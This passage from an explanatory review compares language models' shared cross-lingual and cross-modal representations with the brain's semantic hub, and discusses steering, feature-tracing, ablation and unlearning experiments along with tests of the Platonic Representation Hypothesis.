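In the second test, English had no clear advantage for arithmetic. When Llama-3 was about to produce a digit, the digit and its English name were about equally probable until around layer 25, after which the digit became more probable.

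The result was clearer for programs. At 6,923 commas inside lists in the programming language Python, Llama-2's middle layers were closer to the word "and" than to whatever came next in the program. A person would continue such a list with "and" in English, but doing so in the program would be an error. "Or" and "not" were less probable than "and", so a general leaning towards short English words is an unlikely explanation. At 540 places where a program passes a value to a function, the early and middle layers were closer to the English name for the value's role, such as "end" for the point where a count stops, than to the value itself, which had not yet appeared. Python is closer to English than pictures are, however, because it borrows much of its vocabulary from English.

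The strictest control compared sentences with formal descriptions of their structure. For "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", the description records that Eleanor is the seller and Evelyn the recipient. The two texts share many words, so similar hidden states might reflect only this overlap. Wu and colleagues took 2,233 sentences with two names and swapped the names in the descriptions, which made the descriptions wrong but kept the same words. The sentences' hidden states were still closer to those of the correct descriptions, even when the team also shuffled the parts of the description, although BLOOM did hardly better than chance. Shared words cannot explain the above-chance results, because a model that ignored how the words relate would do no better than chance.

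### Pictures and sounds

The evidence beyond text comes from three models. LLaVA and Chameleon take pictures and text, and SALMONN takes sound and text. Wu and colleagues compared how LLaVA and Chameleon represent 1,000 photographs and their captions, and how SALMONN represents 1,000 ten-second recordings and their labels, such as "duck quacking". The representations of matching pairs were more similar than those of non-matching pairs, especially in the middle layers.

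These models have no vocabulary entries for pieces of a picture or a sound, so the team could not run the second test. It could still use the logit lens to find the word closest to each piece. For plain squares of red, green, blue or black, the closest word in LLaVA's vocabulary was the name of the colour a little over 20 per cent of the time in the best layer, which is far above chance for a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. With photographs, LLaVA's hidden states for a patch were much closer to the name of the object in that patch than to the name of a random object. In Chameleon, this held at only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

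Every comparison in these experiments was with English text. Wu and colleagues did not compare a picture of a dog with a bark, because none of the three models takes both. If the representations of pictures and barks each resemble those of English captions, they probably resemble each other somewhat, but two things that resemble a third do not always resemble each other. Developers also commonly build such models on top of an existing text model, which might explain why other kinds of data are represented similarly to English. The brain's hub, as its supporters describe it, connects every sense to every other, and people do not need captions to learn to see.

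### Changing the hidden states

Similar hidden states might be a by-product of training that has no effect on the model's output. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues used English words to alter the hidden states for other data types and checked whether the output changed as predicted.

The researchers first tried to change the tone of Spanish and Chinese text. They subtracted the hidden state for "Bad" from the one for "Good" at a middle layer, then added a multiple of the difference as the model continued each of 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese openings. Reversing the subtraction should make the text more negative. English words worked about as well as words in the language of the text, and sometimes better. In Llama-2, the English pair lowered the average sentiment score of Spanish continuations from 0.144 to 0.097, while the Spanish pair left it at 0.143. The researchers used a middle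 layer because they wanted the effect to depend on the shared space, and "Good" and "Bueno" may already have similar lists of numbers in the vocabulary.

For arithmetic, Wu and colleagues used 846 sums written in the form "4=1+3". They shifted the hidden state at the "+" from "three" towards "two", so that the model would write 2. The equation would then be wrong unless the model added "+1" to give "4=1+2+1". With the best strength of intervention, it did this in more than 90 per cent of cases. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a change in the model's reasoning, but a simpler explanation is that the model takes the "4=1+2" it has written as input and completes the sum in the obvious way. The digit 2 is good evidence that English number words can alter the model's arithmetic, but the "+1" adds little to that evidence.

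An experiment on code tried to make the model write `range(0, end)`, which states the starting point, instead of `range(end)`, which starts at zero by default. Adding the difference between the model's representations of the words "start" and "end" did this in up to 67 per cent of 159 cases in Llama-2. Llama-3 was unsuitable for the test because it usually wrote the longer form anyway.

With pictures, a model might simply repeat whatever word the researchers inserted. To test for this, they showed Chameleon images of two colours and replaced the hidden states for one of them with the word for a third colour. If the model were only repeating the inserted word, it should also have got the untouched colour wrong. An intervention therefore counted as a success only if the model named both the new colour and the untouched one, which it did in over 80 per cent of cases at the best layer. There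 were only 48 cases, all made from four colours, because Chameleon could not reliably recognise others.

In the experiment with 1,000 animal sounds, SALMONN had to say whether each animal was a mammal. When the team shifted the hidden states for a mammal's sound towards the name of an animal that is not a mammal, "No" became more probable, and the reverse shift made "Yes" more probable. Since neither answer names an animal, the model must have used the inserted name to retrieve a fact about that animal.

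These results show that later layers can use states derived from English when the input is not English. However, the best figures come from the most favourable intervention strengths or layers, and a strong intervention may cause processing that the model would not otherwise do. Finding out how much the model relies on the shared space without intervention requires tracing its normal processing.

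### Tracing features from one language to another

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced such processing in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. A single unit in a model often responds to many unrelated things, so the team trained a stand-in for parts of the model. It was made of 30 million features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as smallness or an opening quotation mark in French. The team could then trace which features influenced which others as the model produced an answer.

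Researchers asked a language model, in English, French and Chinese, to complete a sentence about the opposite of "small". In each language, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while separate features represented the language and led the model to output "large", *grand* or 大. Of the 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 mattered enough in every language to appear in all three simplified diagrams, so the processing was similar but not identical.

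Lindsey and colleagues then changed each part separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat produced the opposite of "hot", again in that language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The synonym swap worked only with features at about four times their normal strength, which is a reason for caution about such interventions.

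To find out whether this was typical, the researchers recorded which features were active for paragraphs on many topics and for their translations. They measured overlap as the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either. Translations overlapped more than unrelated paragraphs, mainly in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were more specific to each language. The overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. This is evidence that a shared space is not just a shortcut used by small models.

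Anthropic claims only that Claude "sometimes thinks in a conceptual space that is shared between languages". Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successes. The stand-in also reproduces the original model imperfectly and leaves out what determines where attention heads attend, which mattered in the "small" example.

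Researchers also cannot control how commercial models are trained, so studying those models cannot show what causes a shared space. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained their own small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the share of English from 20 to 90 per cent. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages, from 0 for a feature active in only one to 1 for a feature equally active in all. In the twelve-layer models, the average score rose towards the middle layers and fell again, whatever the share of English. The same happened in a model trained on equal parts of the other four languages and no English.

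Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared middle layers are a property of the architecture. But this may require enough depth, because their models with only four layers did not show the rise and fall. Depth also helped Jackson and colleagues' simulated brains find structure across the senses, though neither result explains the other.

How a model splits words into tokens also matters. Even a tokeniser designed to treat the languages evenly often broke Arabic words into small fragments. The models then used their first few layers to reassemble the words, which left fewer layers for processing their meaning. This may help explain why the models did worse in Arabic even though Arabic words reached the same shared layers.

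### Is the shared space English?

Researchers who agree that models have a shared space still disagree about the role of English in it. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models make key decisions in a space closest to English, whatever the language of the input and output. Using the logit lens, they found that when models processed French, German, Dutch or Mandarin, words carrying much of a sentence's meaning first appeared in a form close to English. They also found that steering a model with English words worked better than steering it with words from the language in use. Lindsey and colleagues give English a smaller role. They consider the middle features of Claude 3.5 Haiku genuinely multilingual, but find that these features connect more directly to English output words, which makes English the default when the model puts a meaning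 into words.

Much of the evidence for the strong claim relies on the logit lens, which may exaggerate the role of English. The logit lens shows which word a hidden state would produce if the model stopped at that layer. If a model's default output language is English, this test would favor English words even if the underlying meaning belonged to no language. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, checked this by applying three methods to the same hidden states, in up to twelve models and 27 languages. The first was the ordinary logit lens, and the second was the tuned lens, which adjusts each middle layer to predict the final output. The third used the hidden states' numerical values without converting them to words. It estimated where each language's hidden states typically lie at a given layer, then identified which language's region a new hidden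 state falls into.

The ordinary logit lens detected considerably more English than the other two methods. In Llama-3.1, it still gave English a large share in the later middle layers, where the method based on regions already favoured the language of the text. This difference doesn't show which method is right. Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens because adjusting the middle layers to predict a Chinese output could erase a real detour through English. The method based on regions learns from texts labelled by language, so it may pick up any lasting trace of the input language, whether or not the model uses it. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent record of a model's internal language to check against. Their results do rule out treating the logit lens's percentage of English as a fact about how the model works.

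They also found that in Llama-2 and Aya-23, a multilingual model, hidden states for different languages mixed soon after the input and separated again later, while in OLMo-2 the languages stayed in separate regions through nearly all the layers. The OLMo-2 result is compatible with the first test of the semantic hub hypothesis, as the invented example of dogs and rain shows, but it is very different from a single region shared by all languages.

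Interventions that don't rely on the logit lens help to separate English from meaning. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) chose texts that a model translated well between one pair of languages and badly between another. They copied the hidden state at the end of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying a state from a run that was translating into English switched the output to English from about layer 16, whether or not the two runs used the same text. One layer later, copying a state also improved the content, but only if the state came from a run on the same text.

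A four-choice reading test gave the same timing. On questions that the model mostly got wrong in one language, copying in the hidden state from a correct run in another language gave 22 per cent correct answers at layer 16 and 71 per cent at layer 17. A state copied from a different question never did much better than guessing. Switches to a language other than English mostly came later, at layers 22 to 24, and closely related languages such as Norwegian and Swedish hardly switched at all. The order was the same in two larger models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

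Qian and Scherrer call the early signal an English default. It came from runs in which the model was told to translate into English, so it may partly reflect that instruction, though instructions to use other languages did not transfer as early. The signal worked equally well when the hidden states came from unrelated texts, which suggests that it sets the output language more than it carries an English version of the thought. However, the experiment changed only the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and information about the content could have been present earlier at other words.

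*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion to Schut and colleagues. It reports that GPT and Gemini models answered questions better in the original language than in English translation, for every language tested, and concludes that models are "locally monolingual", relying on the input language for internal processing as well as for wording. Better answers are only indirect evidence of that, because a translation can lose details that a question depends on, and this would also hurt a model with a shared space. The result does count against the idea that converting everything to English is always the best strategy for a model, which weakens one reason for expecting models to do so.

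The experiments favour a shared space with some language-specific processing throughout, and with English as the likely default for output in models trained mostly on English. The small size of the original models is not a serious objection to the findings about languages, because the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama behaved much like the small ones and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than its smaller relative. However, none of these teams examined the internals of the largest models of 2026. The evidence for pictures and sounds is much weaker, because it comes from three models from 2023 and 2024, and the later studies of shared features and default languages all used text.

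## How far does a model's shared space resemble the brain's semantic hub?

The hub-and-spoke theory depends on some features of the brain's semantic hub more than others. If information from the senses could easily bypass the hub, the theory could no longer explain how people come to group pears with oranges. The hub's location matters less, since it could serve the same function at the back of the brain instead of the front. A model's shared space can therefore differ from the hub in many ways without weakening the comparison, as long as it has the features the theory needs.

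| Feature | Brain's semantic hub | Model's shared space | Does the theory need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | A region at the front of both temporal lobes | A format for hidden states, clearest in a band of middle layers | Not the position, only units that all the senses use |
| Route | The senses meet in one place, with few ways round it | Each layer passes on everything it received, and attention can link any two data types directly | Yes |
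| Origin | Senses first and words later, all shaping the hub | Usually text first, with vision or sound attached afterwards | Not the order, but the senses must help to shape the hub |
| Anchor of the code | No one sense | Often the main training language | Probably, to a degree |
| Recurrence | Signals travel to the hub and back | One pass up the layers for each token, whose output can return as new input | Yes, for traffic in both directions between hub and spokes |
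| Task control | Largely separate regions | Instructions are tokens like any others and affect the same hidden states | Yes, some separation |

### A region and a format

The brain's hub is a piece of tissue, but a model's shared space is more like a common format than a place where information comes together. Every token has its own hidden state at every layer, so a photograph that takes up 258 tokens has 258 hidden states at each layer, and the words of a question about it add more. Many of these hidden states can lie in the shared space at the same time.

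The theory does not need the hub to have a fixed position. The simulated networks of Jackson and colleagues had no anatomy, and *Breakdown of category-specific word representations in a brain-constrained neurocomputational model* simulates semantic dementia in a network of cortical areas where concepts form through simulated experience, without being assigned to any area beforehand. But the theory does need a set of units that all the senses have to use, and it is much less clear that transformers have one.

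### Ways round the hub

In the simulations, networks made poor use of a central hub once pairs of senses also had their own meeting points. Transformers may well have the same weakness. When a model answers a question about a picture, an attention head at any layer can move information straight from an image token to a word token, even if that information isn't in a shared format yet. Another head can do the same for sound and text. Training rewards only the right answer, so it doesn't directly favor the shared format.

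Transformers have no bottleneck, either. Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so later layers can hold the texture of a patch of fur as well as the information that it belongs to a dog. The best simulated network also had shortcuts, but Jackson and colleagues suspect that these have different effects from the skip connections in deep networks. A skip connection carries everything in one layer forward to a later one, while their shortcuts link individual pairs of units, with strengths that the network has to learn.

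However, besides its attention heads, each layer has a feed-forward part, a large set of units that each respond to some pattern in a hidden state and add something to it. A patch of fur and the word "dog" go through the same units, with the same connections. In the simulated pair hubs, by contrast, the route from sight to words and the route from sight to action used different units.

However, sharing units matters less if a network has enough of them to use different ones for pictures and text. The simulated networks had only 60 hidden units, while a language model has thousands in each layer. Whether it divides them this way depends on training. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a unit that responds to airplanes and airports in both pictures and text, as a hub would require, and another that responds to donuts and carrots. A fairer test would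 train a small transformer on the sixteen invented items from the simulations and score it the same way.

### Attaching hearing to a text model

All the senses help to shape the brain's hub, but most models that take pictures or sound start as finished text models. In LLaVA, for example, a separately trained vision network analyses the picture, and a small connecting module converts the results into lists of numbers that fit the space the text model has already learned from text.

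In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how three models of this kind handle sound. The models had to identify an animal from its call, or a speaker's emotion, gender or language. For each possible answer, such as "angry", the team looked for feed-forward units that were more active for angry voices than for other voices, and for units that were more active for sentences such as "The speaker feels angry" than for sentences about other emotions. Some units were in both groups, and matching sounds and sentences shared more units than mismatched ones in all nine combinations of model and task that could be tested.

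Using only text, the team then calculated how activity in these common units differed between two answers, and added that difference to the units' activity while the model processed audio. In Qwen2.5-Omni, this could make the model answer "happy" for every silent recording, up from 20 per cent without the change. Changing randomly chosen units instead raised this to 45 per cent at most.

The models Lin and colleagues tested also differ in how audio input was added. Developers retrained the text model on sound and text together for Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, but for DeSTA2.5-Audio they left it frozen and trained only an adapter. The intervention worked better than random changes for 18 and 17 of 24 answers in the two retrained models, but for only 7 of 24 in the frozen one. This might mean that a text model has to change before sound can properly share its units. However, DeSTA2.5-Audio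 is also built on a different text model and receives a written transcript of any speech. Either difference could contribute to the result, and three models are too few to separate the causes.

Even in the frozen model, some units served both sound and text. According to Lin and colleagues, Schwettmann and colleagues had identified similar units for pictures in 2023, which convert visual information into the corresponding concept in a frozen text model. Because nobody retrained these units, images and sounds could not have shaped them. They fit well with how a hub is used, but poorly with the theory's account of how it forms.

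The shared code's anchor depends on how the model was trained. If text shaped the space, its patterns for pears and oranges will be similar because people write about both as fruit, not because the model has combined how they look and taste. According to the theory, the brain's hub should not favour one sense so strongly, or it would repeat that sense's mistakes. Language is less misleading than a single sense, since people use it to describe what they learn from all their senses. The anchor also varies with the mix of training data, as the results from BLOOM show.

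### The modality gap

Image and text vectors in the same model often occupy separate regions. Researchers call this the modality gap, and a simple measure of it is the distance between the two averages:

gap = |mean(image vectors) − mean(text vectors)|

A gap does not rule out a shared space, as OLMo-2's separate regions for languages did not. But it is harder to reconcile with a hub whose pattern for a dog is much the same however the dog is perceived. How serious this mismatch is depends on whether later layers use the difference.

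One explanation for the gap is a difference in the input. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) argue that text tokens enter a model carrying much less meaning than image tokens, so the early layers mainly build up the text's meaning before combining it with the picture. When they replaced image tokens with the text tokens closest in meaning, the early layers attended more to those positions.

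Pictures and words seem to come together later in a model's processing. Wu and colleagues found that the representations of photographs and their captions were most alike in the middle layers, and Lin and colleagues found that the units serving both sound and text were concentrated in later layers. The brain's hub also comes after several stages of processing within each sense.

Comparing whole vectors can hide what two data types have in common. Lin and colleagues measured how much of the variation in cosine similarity between sounds and sentences came from whether they matched. For emotion, gender and language, it was less than 2 per cent in every model, and for animals at most 9.7 per cent. When they compared only the most relevant units, the share was between 9 and 92 per cent. They used this result to criticise the cosine evidence of Wu and colleagues, who tested only one audio model,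 on sounds other than speech. The criticism is fair as a general warning, but the two teams measured different things, since Lin and colleagues compared the activity of feed-forward units, while Wu and colleagues compared hidden states and subtracted the similarity of non-matching pairs.

The gap might disappear if a model learned from all its data types from the start. *Mind the Gap No More* (2026) attributes the gap to separately attached encoders, the networks that convert pictures or other data for the text model. It proposes representing every data type with tokens from a single vocabulary, and offers a proof that a gap of zero at the input stays zero through all the layers. The demonstration uses DNA sequences, which are already strings of letters, so it provides little evidence about pictures.

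Chameleon, which Meta trained on pictures and text together, is a better test. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, it represented photographs and their captions similarly. Unlike LLaVA, it hardly linked parts of a photograph to the names of the objects in them. Learning from pictures and text together may produce a shared space that is less tied to words, and so more like the brain's hub. But this is only one comparison, between two models that differ in many other ways.

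Some researchers instead use "modality gap" to mean a loss of accuracy. *TokenSwap* (2026) reports that models' accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points when a picture replaced one word in a question, and by around 20 points when pictures replaced more words. A gap between vectors might contribute to this, but so might failures to recognise the pictures.

### Feedback and control

In the brain, signals travel from the spokes to the hub and back. A transformer processes each token in one pass from the bottom layer to the top, and later layers cannot send anything back to earlier ones within that pass. Information from later layers can return to earlier ones only through an output token, which becomes input for the next pass. LLaVA and SALMONN also cannot produce pictures or sounds from the shared space. SALMONN, for example, can take in a bark but can only write about it.

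Recurrence can also bring in context. Hoffman and colleagues added a buffer to their simulated hub so that what came before could influence its current state. Transformers use attention to bring in context. The theory seems compatible with either method.

A simulated hub did worse when task signals fed directly into it, which suggests that the brain's hub keeps task information out more strictly than a model's shared space does. The brain keeps control and concepts largely apart. *Controlled semantic cognition relies upon dynamic and flexible interactions* (Chiou, Humphreys and colleagues, 2018) predicts from this separation that unfamiliar and demanding tasks should increase communication between the two systems. Transformers have no component built for control. An instruction such as "sort these by shape" is made of tokens like any other text, and attention can mix it into the hidden state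 for "pear".

Training may still produce some separation between control and content. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers found one group of features for a concept, such as China, and another for what the prompt asks about it, such as its capital city or currency. They could ablate or strengthen each group separately. The separation was incomplete, because after they removed the features for giving a word's first letter, the model still favoured single letters, including the K, E and A of "break". Control and content can thus occupy different parts of the same hidden state. This may be enough for the theory, which requires only that the task leave the concept intact.

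### Damaging a model on purpose

Damage to a semantic hub should also remove a concept however it is accessed, as in semantic dementia. Researchers can run a similar test on a model by disabling parts of it, which is called ablation.

The results for languages at first seem to support the comparison. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) took six models and set to zero the 1 per cent of parameters that mattered most for English, Chinese and French alike. The hidden states then carried less information about sentence structure in all three languages. Removing parameters that mattered mainly for one language had more selective effects and left the models working overall.

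But the damage from removing shared parameters went far beyond semantic dementia. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and can be read as the number of words the model is effectively choosing between. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, far worse than guessing at random from its whole vocabulary. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the removal may have corrupted the model generally. They also removed the same proportion of parameters from every layer, so the experiment cannot show where a hub might be.

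Other studies disagree about how much models rely on units shared by several languages. According to *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025), switching off shared units in recent models harms every language far more than switching off units specific to one language, while in older models such as LLaMA-1 the two effects were similar. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) finds that each language depends mostly on its own units and on units it shares with some other languages. Most of these results are based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) warns that a model can get worse at predicting text without getting worse at tasks.

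Some ablations damage a model's ability to turn the contents of the shared space into output, but not the space itself. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), researchers switched off units in LLaMA3-8B that lead from the shared space into the output language. The model often wrote gibberish, but sometimes it gave a sensible answer in the wrong language, so in those cases the meaning had survived. Similarly, in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), switching off units for one programming language mainly harmed performance in that language, though not in every setting.

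Lin and colleagues' experiment on sound comes closer to removing particular concepts. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, switching off the units common to sound and text harmed the matching task before it harmed the others. Both exceptions were in the frozen model. Qwen2.5-Omni began to fail at recognising animals after losing 1,745 units, but its other abilities held up until it had lost about 36,000. Switching off units chosen with "furious" instead of "angry" had nearly the same effect, so the units respond to more than one word. But all the questions were about recordings, so the experiment did not check whether a model that no longer recognised a bark had also lost the word "dog".

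Several teams have compared damaged models with people who have aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, added random noise to one layer of LLaVA at a time and had it name pictures. Errors of meaning, such as calling peas "corn", came mainly from damage to layers 17 to 29 of 40. Damage to the first ten layers mostly left the model unable to answer. For 97.8 per cent of 278 stroke patients, some form of damage reproduced the patient's counts for at least six of seven kinds of response.

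That figure is less impressive than it seems because the team chose each patient's best match from 4,000 kinds of damage, each repeated 50 times. With only five tries, damaged models matched 35 per cent of patients on six categories, compared with 26 per cent for artificial profiles with no realistic links between the categories. Stroke patients also make errors of meaning without having lost the concept, so hub damage cannot be inferred from these errors alone.

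The location of any such hub in a model is also uncertain. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) ablated parts of five small text models and found that problems with meaning came disproportionately from the early layers. The models' mix of symptoms was largely unlike that of patients. In a model with 7 billion parameters, damage to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms. This somewhat resembles the mild effect of damage to one anterior temporal lobe, but it suggests that no single layer is indispensable in the way the two lobes together seem to be.

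The clearest evidence against a single store of concepts comes from teaching models to forget. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to suppress facts about 250 people, places and other things, using either names or pictures. They tested the models on the same facts using both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen3-VL-8B with the method that suppressed the most.

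| Training to forget | Questions by name | Questions by picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 82.6 |
| By name | 49.8 | 71.0 |
| By picture | 62.9 | 45.2 |

After training to forget by name, for example, the model answered that it did not know where Taylor Swift was born, but gave "West Reading" when shown her picture. This is more like word deafness, which blocks only one route to a concept, than semantic dementia. Some of the forgetting carried over, especially from pictures to names, so the two routes are not independent. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) notes that forgetting does not transfer reliably between languages either.

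Liu and colleagues point out, however, that training a model to forget a fact may block access to it without erasing it. A closer equivalent of semantic dementia would be to ablate the units that a model uses for dogs in every data type, then test it with a photograph, a bark and the word. If the model had a hub like the brain's, it should fail all three tests but still be able to describe the colours in the photograph and the pitch of the bark.

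## Do models trained separately on text and images arrive at the same representation?

Developers usually add pictures to a model already trained on text, so its representations of pictures may fit those of words only because training forced them to. Comparing models trained separately avoids this problem. If a vision model trained without captions and a language model trained without pictures both represent dogs as similar to wolves and unlike telephones, the match can't come from training one model to fit the other.

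*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that separately trained models come to represent data in similar ways, and more so as they improve. It proposes that neural networks with different data, modalities and training goals are converging on a single statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know the world only by the shadows it casts on a wall. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and improving models would recover more and more of the reality that produces them.

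### Why one world might lead to one representation

The mathematical argument starts with how often things occur together. Some models learn by distinguishing things that occur together from things that don't. Huh and colleagues show that the ideal solution for such a model is

sim(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. Suppose that 10 per cent of scenes contain a dog, 5 per cent contain a lead and 4 per cent contain both. By chance, only 0.5 per cent would contain both, so the ratio is 8 and its logarithm is about 2.1. If every scene had exactly one picture and exactly one description, these probabilities would be the same for pictures as for text. A vision model and a language model would then arrive at the same similarities without any contact.

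Huh and colleagues calculated how similar colours are from how often they occur together in photographs, and compared the results with colour similarities in language models trained on text. Both sets of similarities roughly matched those that people perceive.

Outside this idealised world, two models could do equally well with different representations. Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect agreement anyway. First, the more tasks a model has to do, the fewer representations will work for all of them. (Ila Fiete's suggestion that a complex enough problem might have only one solution relies on the same idea.) Second, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Third, neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions rather than needlessly complicated ones.

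These reasons apply more clearly to two vision models than to a vision model and a language model, since the simplest way to represent pictures may not be the simplest way to represent text. Pictures and text also carry different information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to draw a picture meaning "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the models' representations can match only to the extent that pictures and text contain the same information, and leave open whether this limit matters in practice.

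### Counting shared neighbours

Cosine similarity cannot directly compare a vision model's hidden states with a language model's, because the lists often differ in length and the same position means different things in each. Researchers instead check which items each model places close together. They take n pictures with captions, give the pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model, and find the k items closest to each item in each model. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

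score = (1/n) × Σ |Vₖ(i) ∩ Lₖ(i)| / k

Here Vₖ(i) is the set of the k items closest to item i in the vision model, and Lₖ(i) is the corresponding set in the language model. The vertical bars give the number of items in both sets, and the sum runs over all n items. A score of 1 means every item has the same k neighbours in both models.

The table gives an invented example with five items.

| Item | Two nearest in the vision model | Two nearest in the language model | Shared, k = 1 | Shared, k = 2 |
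|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pear | light bulb, orange | orange, light bulb | 0 | 2 |
| Orange | pear, light bulb | pear, light bulb | 1 | 2 |
| Light bulb | pear, orange | orange, pear | 0 | 2 |
| Dog | wolf, orange | wolf, light bulb | 1 | 1 |
| Wolf | dog, orange | dog, light bulb | 1 | 1 |

With one neighbour, the models agree on three of the five items, for a score of 0.6. With two, they share 8 of a possible 10 neighbours, for a score of 0.8. The pear's nearest neighbour is the light bulb in the vision model and the orange in the language model, but this difference disappears at k = 2 because both models group all three objects together. A larger k is therefore a coarser test, and it also makes chance agreement more likely. Two unrelated models would share k/(n − 1) of their neighbours on average, which here is 0.25 for one neighbour and 0.5 for two.

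Another weakness of small sets is that an item's nearest neighbours may not be much like it. The dog's second neighbour is an orange or a light bulb only because the set contains nothing more similar. Adding a cat might make the models agree, while adding a husky might make them disagree about the wolf's neighbours, if huskies look more like wolves than captions about them suggest.

Huh and colleagues compared language and vision models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, measuring what share of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two models had in common. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with vision models, and the relationship was roughly a straight line. More detailed captions also increased the overlap. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether the rest is noise or real disagreement.

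### Searching among 15 million items

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Back into Plato's Cave* that 1,024 items were too few. They kept the same Wikipedia items as starting points but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections, called galleries. Their main vision model was DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, and their main language model was OpenLlama, with 3 billion parameters.

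With 1,024 items to search, the two models scored 0.135 for ten neighbours and 0.058 for one. With 15 million, the scores fell to 0.008 and 0.001. In a small set, both models may match a car with another car because there are few cars to choose from. In a large set, the models can make different but reasonable matches: the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car.

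Finding the same neighbour among millions of items is harder for any two models, so Koepke and colleagues also compared models of the same modality. Two sizes of OpenLlama agreed on the single nearest neighbour about 60 per cent of the time, whether they searched a thousand items or a million. Two sizes of DINOv2 agreed 35 to 45 per cent of the time. The size of the search alone doesn't explain the drop across modalities, because the score for one neighbour fell fiftyfold there, while scores for models of the same modality fell by half at most over the same range.

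Weak models and poor captions don't explain the fall either. The score also fell as the gallery grew when the team used larger versions of both models, language models from other families, and other vision models. When the team had a Gemini model write captions of about 500 words for a million images, the scores were higher but still fell as the gallery grew. Comparisons of text with sound and of text with video showed the same pattern, though in galleries of only 100,000 items.

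However, the score stayed steady when the team increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the gallery, always taking 1 per cent of it. The original experiment used about the same proportion, ten neighbours out of 1,024, so it tested whether the models sort items into similar broad groups. They still do so with millions of items.

Even a score of 0.008 is far above chance, which defenders of the hypothesis could cite in its favour. Koepke and colleagues put it at about 800 times chance, though the actual figure should be nearer 12,000, since ten random neighbours out of 15 million would give a score of about 0.0000007. They argue that chance is the wrong standard because identical representations would agree at every level of detail. An overlap of about 1 per cent, however unlikely by chance, is therefore evidence of partial agreement, not of convergence on one representation. Their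 argument seems right. A score this far above chance shows that the models have something in common, but two language models score far higher on the same test.

### Does agreement keep rising as models improve?

The hypothesis also predicts that better language models will agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models, including many newer ones. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, agreement levelled off among the stronger models. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than the newer models' own average did.

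The trend partly continued when the team measured language ability by next-word prediction or a test of common sense, which are closer to the measures Huh and colleagues used. The levelling off therefore depends somewhat on the measure of language ability. The team also kept the vision model fixed in each comparison, which could have limited the agreement, though the result was the same with all four sizes of DINOv2. Koepke and colleagues leave it to future work to repeat this check while improving both models together.

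Real pictures and captions also do not match one to one. A photograph of a dog can have many captions, and the caption "a dog on a beach" fits many photographs. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with up to eleven captions per image or twelve images per caption, and the score fell as they added captions or images. But much of this fall comes from the measure. When one caption has twelve images, the nearest neighbours of each image are likely to be the other eleven, whereas the caption's nearest neighbour has to be a different caption. A version of the score that allowed for this remained stable, so the experiment is stronger evidence against the original test than against the hypothesis.

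### Broad categories and finer distinctions

To find out what the models do agree on, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, with long captions written by Gemini. They ranked all pairs of images by how far apart each model placed them, then correlated the rankings from different models. The correlation was about 0.82 for two vision models of different families and about 0.95 for two of the same family. For a vision model and a language model, it was only 51 to 58 per cent of the correlation between two vision models. Lengthening the captions beyond 100 to 250 words did little more to improve agreement, so details missing from the captions explain only part of the gap.

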